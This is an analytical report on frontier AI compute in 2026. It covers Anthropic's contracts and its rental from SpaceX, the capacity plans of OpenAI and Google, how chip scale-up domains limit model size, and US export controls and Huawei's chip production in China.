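Anthropic would get less computing power than other developers for the same spending, because it has been paying more for some of its chips. It told investors that computing on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than on multi-year ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These contracts cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter and were one of the two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

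Anthropic needed short-term capacity partly because it had planned cautiously. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company ordered computing power on the assumption that growth would be near the 10th percentile of its expectations (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). That protected it from owing more than it could pay, but demand then grew faster than its capacity.

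### Renting Colossus from a competitor

SpaceX had chips available. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 MW of power. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traced how the deal grew by comparing the two companies' filings:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion after full delivery, expected in December |
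| Maximum total | about $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Contract runs until | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Earliest date to give 90 days' notice | after three months | January and March 2027, under two agreements |

The June deal covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If the chips in Colossus 2 were Blackwells, this was the equivalent of about 516,000 H100s, and Anthropic paid:

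$1.25 billion ÷ (516,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $3.30 per H100-equivalent per hour

Long contracts had cost $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. Epoch AI reported a 30% rise in rental prices for early 2026, but Anthropic was paying roughly one and a half to two times even that higher price. Google agreed to pay still more, at $920 million a month for 110,000 SpaceX chips from October 2026, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour.

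Either company can end the Anthropic agreements, so Anthropic could lose part of this capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told American regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

The rental to Anthropic leaves SpaceXAI with much less computing power than SpaceX's chip count suggests. At Dylan Patel's figure of $25 million to $40 million a year per megawatt, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 0.9 to 1.5 GW. The two Colossus sites together had only about 1.25 GW of IT power in late 2026. SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2, but Anthropic could soon be using most of the computing power there.

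### What Anthropic was using in late 2026

Anthropic's third-quarter bill gives a rough idea of how much computing it had running. This estimate uses Patel's SpaceX prices for the short-term contracts and his usual range of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt for the rest:

short-term: $20 billion a year ÷ $25–40 million ≈ 0.5–0.8 GW

long-term: $19.5 billion a year ÷ $10–15 million ≈ 1.3–1.9 GW

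total ≈ 1.8–2.7 GW

The true figure may be higher, because Trainium and TPU chips tend to be cheaper to rent. Epoch AI's data on individual sites suggest a similar size. Its June projections put five data centers used by Anthropic at a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents by late September, or about 2.2 GW at 865 H100-equivalents per MW. That total includes 820,000 at New Carlisle and 510,000 at another Amazon site, but excludes Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 and many smaller sites.

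Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. This now looks high for Anthropic, because its capacity would have to roughly double in the last three months of the year, and the rest of the SpaceX delivery would provide only part of that increase.

### What it has signed for

Anthropic disclosed its contracts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, and in later amendments. Parekh lists several of the largest from an earlier draft:

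| Supplier | Commitment | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU chips) | over $160 billion | draft |
| Google Cloud | about $121.3 billion | November amendment |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | October filing |
| Amazon | about $110 billion | draft |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion | draft |
| Microsoft | about $31 billion | draft |

News reports gave totals from $517 billion to $750 billion because they counted different contracts. The total in the November 10 amendment was $900.9 billion, including leases for chips and buildings. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

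If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would spend about $100 billion in those 12 months. It would have to buy about $30 billion of computing beyond the $70.7 billion it had already committed to, at short notice and probably at high prices. The gap would be smaller if the $70.7 billion leaves out months of the SpaceX rental that either side could still cancel.

Much of Anthropic's contracted capacity is still far from ready. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that by June 30 the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started and were due to begin between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic reserves buildings and power early and chooses the chips later, when it knows better what it needs.

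Some of the capacity may never arrive. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in the November 2 amendment was for arrangements that could still be cancelled or that depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda cannot lease a building for it. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by September 2027, so these conditions mainly affect how much computing power it will have later.

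The firm contracts carry a different risk, because Anthropic must pay for much of this computing even if it does not use it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can mostly reduce their use or leave with little notice.

### OpenAI's plans to 2030

OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 GW of computing capacity by 2030, and in August it expected to spend about $750 billion on computing by then. These figures come from The Information, as summarized in *Arms race before the IPO* (Long Yue, 2026, in Chinese). The article also reports that Anthropic signed contracts for at least 14.8 GW in 11 months, on top of the 1 to 2 GW it already had, and concludes that Anthropic is well behind. That conclusion is uncertain because it compares OpenAI's target with contracts Anthropic had already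 signed and made public.

OpenAI also has an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes 12 GW as an example. If OpenAI reached that by the end of 2027 and 30 GW by the end of 2030, its growth would slow considerably:

| Period | Power capacity | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 0.2 to 1.9 GW | 3.1× |
| End of 2025 to end of 2027 | 1.9 to 12 GW | 2.5× |
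| End of 2027 to end of 2030 | 12 to 30 GW | 1.4× |

If chips do about 35% more work per watt each year, the last figure would rise to about 1.8-fold growth in computing power, compared with more than fourfold in 2025. OpenAI's plans therefore fit the forecasts of a slowdown after 2027, even if it finds all the money and sites it wants. But it could raise its target again, as it has raised its spending forecast.

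### Who depends on whom

| Developer | Where its computing comes from | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google TPUs, some Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia, some AMD |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with some rented capacity | Nvidia, AMD |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Nvidia |

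Anthropic's position is the most complicated because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also learn about its plans from the computing it orders. To protect itself, Anthropic has built software that moves work between four families of chips, and has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centers that partners run for it.

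Anthropic's suppliers would also lose revenue if they cut it off. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, and no other outside customer used nearly as much. SpaceX received 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Amazon would find it harder than SpaceX to replace that income, because far more companies have software that runs on Nvidia chips than on Trainium.

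## How the design of chip systems limits the size of models

Two developers with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be able to serve the same models. H100-equivalents measure how much arithmetic chips can do, but a large model also needs a group of closely connected chips with enough memory to hold it. In late 2025, Nesov argued that Google and Anthropic had better systems for this than OpenAI, and he expected them to offer larger models until 2028 or 2029, apart from a few months in 2026.

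### Why a large model needs closely linked chips

A chip can use a model's parameters quickly only if they are in its HBM. At one byte per parameter, a model with 6 trillion parameters takes up 6,000 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H200 has 141 GB of HBM and a B200 has 180 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Storing the parameters alone would take 43 H200s or 34 B200s.

The chips also need working memory, mainly to store a record of each user's prompt and the answer so far. Hundreds of users share one copy of the model, and AI agents build up very long records, so working memory can take as much space as the parameters.

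Most of the largest models are *mixtures of experts*, a kind of sparse model whose layers contain many blocks called experts. Each token goes to only a few experts, but the tokens from hundreds of users together use nearly all of them. The chips therefore read almost the whole model at every step, and any chip may have to send data to any other.

This works best inside one rack, according to *Reiner Pope*, study notes on the chip designer's April 2026 lecture. Nvidia's NVLink connects every chip in a rack to every other at full speed, while links between racks are about eight times slower.

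A *scale-up domain* is a group of chips linked so fast that they can work almost as one machine. In Nvidia's older systems it is a server with eight chips, and in the NVL72 systems it is a rack with 72. The feasible size of a model grows with the HBM in one domain, especially for reasoning models, as *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* explains. The last column below assumes that parameters take one byte each and fill half the memory:

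| System | HBM in one scale-up domain | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Nvidia H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.3 trillion |
| Eight Nvidia B200s | 1.44 TB | 0.7 trillion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | 3 trillion |
| Google Trillium | 8 TB | 4 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 14 TB | 7 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 10 trillion |
| Google Ironwood, 256 chips | 50 TB | 25 trillion |
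| Nvidia Rubin Ultra (planned) | about 150 TB | 75 trillion |

A model with 6 trillion parameters needs at least four times the memory of an eight-chip server. It would fill a Trainium 2 Ultra system, leaving no working memory, but would leave 8 to 14 TB free on an NVL72 rack.

These limits are approximate. Blackwell chips can calculate with four-bit numbers, which take half a byte each, so using them would double the figures in the last column. Google can link up to 9,216 Ironwood chips, but each one connects directly only to its neighbors. Data may have to pass through several chips, so a very large model might run less efficiently than the total memory suggests.

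Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is faster but hardly larger. Each of its 72 chips has 288 gigabytes of HBM, the same as a B300, but reads it at about 20 TB a second instead of 8.

### What happens when a model does not fit

A developer can still run a model that is too large for one domain by putting consecutive groups of layers on different servers and passing each token through them in order. Engineers call this *pipelining*. Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and previously worked on TPU design at Google, discussed it in a lecture hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. A summary of the lecture, *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served* (2026), reports that pipelining solves the problem of fitting the parameters. The main advantage of a large domain is speed, because more chips read parameters at the same time.

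The model with 6 trillion parameters shows the difference. Its parameters would just fit on six servers with eight H200s each. An H200 reads 4.8 TB a second, so one server reads 38.4 TB a second, and the servers have to take turns:

six H200 servers in a chain: 6 TB ÷ 38.4 TB/s ≈ 156 milliseconds per token

one GB200 NVL72 rack: 6 TB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 10 milliseconds per token

A user would get at most about 6 tokens a second from the chain and 96 from the rack. Both would be slower in practice, because the chips also have to read the working memory and exchange data.

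All the servers in the chain can work at the same time, because the first can start on a new group of users while the second works on the previous one. But six groups are then in the chain at once, and every server needs working memory for all of them. Pipelining therefore reduces the space each server needs for parameters but not the space it needs for working memory, which is a serious drawback when prompts are long.

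Slow writing also holds back reinforcement learning, because the model has to write long attempts at problems. An attempt of 50,000 tokens would take 2.2 hours on the chain and 9 minutes on the rack. If each round had to wait for the previous one to finish, 90 days would allow about 1,000 rounds on the chain and 15,000 on the rack. Developers can reduce this loss by overlapping rounds or learning from more attempts in each, but they would still fit fewer training steps into the same few months on the chain.

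### The objection from DeepSeek-V3

A reader of Nesov's forecast pointed out that DeepSeek had served its V3 model on groups of 40 servers, with 320 chips in each group. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, a group had 25.6 terabytes, more than a GB300 rack holds. The reader concluded that good engineering can make many small servers work efficiently together.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on two eight-chip servers. DeepSeek spread the experts across more chips, so that each chip held only a few and had more room for users' records. This shows that a model can run across many domains, but not how much the slower links between them reduce performance.

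SemiAnalysis has measured how the number of linked chips affects performance by replaying real coding sessions on GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion parameters. When each user received 148 tokens a second, each chip in a GB300 NVL72 rack, which links 72 chips, produced 16,193 tokens a second, compared with 9,932 for each chip of the same generation in eight-chip servers. The rack therefore produced 63% more tokens per chip, and it reduced the cost of a million tokens from $0.06 to $0.04.

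The penalty should be greater for models that, unlike GLM 5.3, don't fit on one eight-chip B300 server. Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack does up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as eight-chip H200 servers on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and up to 80 times as much on one with 2.8 trillion. These are best cases reported by the seller, and newer chips account for part of the gain. But the advantage is greater for the larger model, as Nesov's argument implies.

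### Epoch AI's index of serving capacity

Arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve, so in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agent work by this index, but only 2.5 times its speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Chips of the same design have 1.9 times as much capacity in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

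Working memory accounts for much of the difference between 2.5 and 25. Suppose a developer serves a model that takes up 500 gigabytes:

| | Total HBM | Left after the parameters | Left per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 72 GB300s | 20,000 GB | 19,500 GB | 271 GB |

Each chip in the rack has about 15 times as much room for users' records, so it can work for many more agents at once. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that a separate test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also found a gain of about 20 times over Nvidia's Hopper generation.

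In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies this index to chip sales to estimate that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year. 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic came with about 1.8 times as much serving capacity as a year earlier. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read their memory, has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year.

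The index models only one kind of work, so the 4.6-fold figure does not apply to short chats or pre-training. But it shows how misleading H100-equivalents can be as a measure of capacity to serve agents. A developer with only GB300 racks could serve about ten times as many agents as a developer with only H100s, even if both had the same total H100-equivalents.

Any such comparison also depends on how fast each user wants an answer. In a November test that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Vera Rubin NVL72 system handled 1,536 requests at once and generated 48,929 tokens a second in total, but only 32 for each request. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens a second in total and 161 for each.

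A seller can report a very large gain over an older system by comparing the two at a speed the older one can barely reach. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300. The choice of speed may explain part of that figure, since Vera Rubin's chips read memory only 2.5 times as fast as GB300's.

### Nesov's forecast for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

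Nesov thought the largest leading models of late 2025 were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, probably with several trillion parameters each. Google could serve such a model on Trillium and Anthropic on Trainium 2 Ultra. OpenAI still relied mostly on eight-chip servers, which in his view forced it to keep GPT-5 smaller. He expected the advantage to change hands as companies installed new systems:

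| Period | Google and Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Models with several trillion parameters, on Trillium and Trainium 2 Ultra | Smaller models, mostly on eight-chip servers |
| Mid to late 2026 | Still mostly the same size | Catches up, with enough NVL72 racks |
| End of 2026 to 2028 | Models with tens of trillions of parameters, on Ironwood | Falls behind again, still on 72-chip racks |
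| Late 2028 or 2029 | | Catches up, with enough Rubin Ultra systems |

The dates depend on how long it takes to install a new system in large numbers. Nvidia launched the GB200 NVL72 in 2024, but Nesov did not expect one developer to have gigawatts of it until 2026. Rubin Ultra was due in 2027, so by the same reasoning OpenAI would not have enough of it before late 2028. Factories and builders produce the parts of a data center over one to two years, so the first fifth of the equipment is ready long before the rest.

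A developer could use that first fifth to train a larger model by reinforcement learning, but not to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. It would have to reduce demand through high prices or usage limits. A company with fewer users would need fewer racks, so Nesov thought xAI might be able to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters to all its users in early 2026, before OpenAI could.

He also attached a condition. OpenAI would fall behind only if it failed to get gigawatts of TPUs or another alternative to Nvidia's systems.

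### The forecast against 2026

NVL72 racks probably became plentiful earlier than Nesov expected. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had already sold nearly 50,000 of them by the end of 2025. If OpenAI had 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell, as Epoch AI assumes, its 1.9 GW included about 450,000 Blackwells. These would fill about 6,200 racks and draw more than 0.9 GW. Some may have been in smaller servers, and OpenAI needed many for research, but the total is close to the gigawatt scale that Nesov expected in 2026.

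The summary of Pope's lecture also suggests an early date. It attributes a recent jump in model size to Blackwell racks, which made it possible in the six months before April 2026 to serve a 5-trillion-parameter model from one domain. If Rubin Ultra reaches customers in 2027 and spreads as quickly as the GB200 did, OpenAI could have large numbers of it in 2028.

Google's part of the forecast is roughly on schedule. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its record third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, enough for about 3,100 groups of 256 chips. Since chips take months to install, many of these would start running around the end of 2026, when Nesov expected the larger models.

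The order of model releases fits the forecast only loosely. GPT-6 Astra held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 169 until November 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Before that release, Epoch AI estimated a 72% chance that Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So OpenAI was probably slightly ahead for a time in 2026, consistent with Nesov's window, before Anthropic passed it.

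But Google, which makes the TPUs, did not hold the record at either point. Developers also keep their parameter counts secret, so Fable 5.2 may lead because of better training methods rather than greater size. Nesov later estimated in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used similar amounts of pre-training compute.

Anthropic's usage limits fit the forecast less well. Anthropic had the systems that Nesov considered better, but it still cut its customers' limits at busy times and then rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. That site has just over 220,000 chips, which add up to only 276,000 H100-equivalents, so at most about 37,000 of them can be Blackwells. The rest are older chips of the kind Nvidia sells mainly in eight-chip servers. Anthropic could use them for smaller models and experiments, but its willingness to pay high prices for them suggests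 that it was short of computing power in general.

Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* notes that Anthropic also serves Claude on several kinds of chips at once. A version that runs well on all of them has to suit the smallest domain. Anthropic could build a model with 25 trillion parameters for Ironwood, but it would then have to run smaller models on much of its other hardware. Anthropic therefore has less reason than Google to use the full memory of Google's chips.

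A model's price is a poor guide to its size, because developers briefly charge a premium for new abilities. A high price could reflect a large model, scarce chips or a lack of competition.

OpenAI has also sought alternatives to Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, it agreed to use 6 GW of AMD chips and announced plans for 10 GW of chips designed with Broadcom, with the first of each due in the second half of 2026. AMD's new rack links 72 chips with about 31 TB of HBM, 50% more than a GB300 rack but less than 256 Ironwood chips. As of August 2026, SemiAnalysis had not added AMD's rack or Google's TPUs to its agent benchmark, so the benchmark could not test the comparison the forecast depends on.

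The prediction that OpenAI would catch up in 2026 has therefore held up fairly well. The more important prediction, that OpenAI would fall behind again until 2028 or 2029, had barely begun to apply by December 2026. That prediction will probably prove wrong if OpenAI gets a system with a much larger domain than NVL72 before Rubin Ultra is widely available.

### How much a larger model would be worth

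A developer with a larger scale-up domain can add experts to a model without increasing the number each token uses. Training compute stays the same because it depends on the active parameters. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* cites a study in which a model that activated one in eight of its parameters performed as well as a dense model trained with about three times as much compute. Activating one in 30 was equivalent to using six times as much. Moving from one in eight to one in 30 nearly quadruples the total parameters and doubles effective compute.

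A competitor without the memory could make up for this by doubling its training compute. How long that takes depends on how fast training compute is growing:

| Growth in training compute | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 5× a year (trend since 2020) | 5 months |
| 2.6× a year (OpenAI from GPT-4 to Astra) | 9 months |
| 1.4× a year (flat budgets) | 25 months |

The advantage of a larger domain would therefore last longer if growth in training compute slowed. A competitor might be able to install larger systems within two years, but it would need the money to replace recently bought racks.

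A shortage of text would reduce the benefit of sparser models, which need more text for training. Nesov projects that a model in 2028 will be 24 times as large as the leading models of 2026 and trained with 15 times the compute. Greater sparsity would raise the gain in effective compute to 30-fold, but developers would have less than a quarter of the text they needed, so he guesses the gain would be closer to 20-fold.

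Developers with many users also have a reason to build smaller models than their systems can hold. Pope's rule of thumb is that total cost is lowest when a developer spends about equally on pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users. As users increase, serving them takes a larger share of the cost, so training a smaller model for longer becomes worthwhile. OpenAI might therefore have kept its main model fairly small even with enough memory for a larger one.

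## Chinese developers and the limits on their access to chips

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba cannot legally buy Nvidia's newest chips, and Chinese factories produce far less computing power than Nvidia does. These developers therefore cannot make up for a shortage of large systems by ordering more, as OpenAI can. Even so, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese and are only months behind the leading American models.

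### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips and machines need an export license. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Other controls limit China's ability to make its own chips. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment.

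The Trump administration then loosened some of these limits. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. President Trump has cleared sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but in 2025 he ruled out sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

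Chinese companies could still use Blackwells by renting them. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply chips to any company headquartered in China. But renting time on another company's chips in Thailand or Malaysia was legal (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, August 2026). BIS had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, so it was unclear whether it could regulate cloud computing.

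A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It regulates the supply of chips to a data center instead of the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a license, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

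989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

OpenAI used more than 100,000 newer chips to train GPT-6 Astra, so the threshold is low enough to cover any rental that matters for a frontier model. Linked sites count together toward the threshold. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies there. It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). That exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can be used to generate product recommendations or train a language model.

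### Smuggled and rented chips

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 GW of Nvidia chips. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, that would be equivalent to about 1.0 million H100s if the chips were all Hoppers, or 1.8 million if they were all Blackwells.

The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that can legally be sold to China. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000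 each on average, which is the price of an AI server.

Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight Blackwells:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips

220,000 × 2,090 W ≈ 0.46 GW

The public figures therefore support less than a third of the 1.5 GW. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data.

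Enforcement has become stricter since the November rule. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data center owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### What Huawei can make

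Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, which are much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output will be about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power.

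HBM is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, before the controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how few Ascends use Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
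| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative. They come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory.

The processors are difficult to make too. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest circuits in several passes with older equipment. It fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC does. More of its chips also have defects, which is a bigger problem for large chips. If defects are spread evenly, the share of good chips falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI uses the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimeters, 70% of which work:

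| Area of the chip | Share that work |
|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% |
| 400 mm² (each half of an Ascend 950) | 35% |
| 665 mm² (each half of an Ascend 910C) | 18% |
| 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei probably made the Ascend 950's processors smaller for this reason. At these rates, the change would double the share of processors that work, although the 70% is an assumption. But smaller processors also make the chip slower, and the 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

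Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in one scale-up domain. Each chip has 128 GB of memory, for a total of about 49 TB, which is more than twice as much as Nvidia's GB300 rack and about as much as 256 of Google's Ironwood chips. Chinese developers therefore should not have to build small models for lack of memory in one domain. Their harder problem is having enough chips and software that uses them well.

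DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. One sign of progress is that the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible.

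DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, but equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s. To match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra at 40% utilization, it would need:

9.4e26 FLOP ÷ (80,000 × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.9e7 seconds ≈ 340 days

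OpenAI could do the same work in under four months on its 100,000 chips. An eleven-month run is longer than the roughly nine months that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, and Huawei's weaker software would probably make it even longer.

### The Horinger data center

Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is about the same size as DeepSeek's planned cluster. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the Huawei site held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in November 2026. That is 7% of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI had estimated for Colossus 2 in August.

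Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* begins by estimating data center power use from satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its equipment can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 MW. Water vapor above one cooling tower, and colored smears in the images where fans were turning, suggested that three of the four were running. Data centers in the area reportedly fill about 76% of their racks, which lowers the estimate of power in use at those three buildings to about 170 MW.

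The images cannot show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed whatever it had been selling four months before each building opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100s, so the newer chips supply almost the whole total:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. With Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2, the central estimate would be about 5%.

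Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found two sites, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, that are probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger. None of the sites they found is nearly as large as the largest American ones.

Weaker chips also make the site expensive to build and run:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
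| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate the extra power use. The higher cost is more of a problem, because a Chinese developer would get about 40% as much computing power as SpaceX for the same money.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stanciuc. How many months behind a model is depends on both the difference in scores and how fast the leaders are improving. On METR's tests, the leaders' time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model with half the leaders' horizon would be 3.6 months behind, and one with a quarter would be 7.2 months behind. At the older pace of one doubling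 every seven months, they would be 7 and 14 months behind.

The lag also changes with every release. OpenAI released Astra in September and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so Kimi K3 fell further behind within four months of coming out. American developers also have unreleased models, so their true lead is longer than a comparison of public models suggests. Any single estimate of the lag could easily be wrong by several months.

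### Why the lag is not longer

A large shortage of computing power need not mean a long delay, because the leaders' past models soon become much cheaper to match. If a follower knows the latest algorithms, its lag depends on how fast the leader's effective compute grows:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

With algorithms improving threefold a year and training compute growing fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A developer with a fifteenth of the leader's training compute could then match the leader's model from a year ago. The table shows the lag for other cases:

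| Leader's advantage in training compute | Compute grows 5× a year | 2.6× a year | 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 9× | 10 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| 14× | 12 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 25× | 14 months | 19 months | 27 months |

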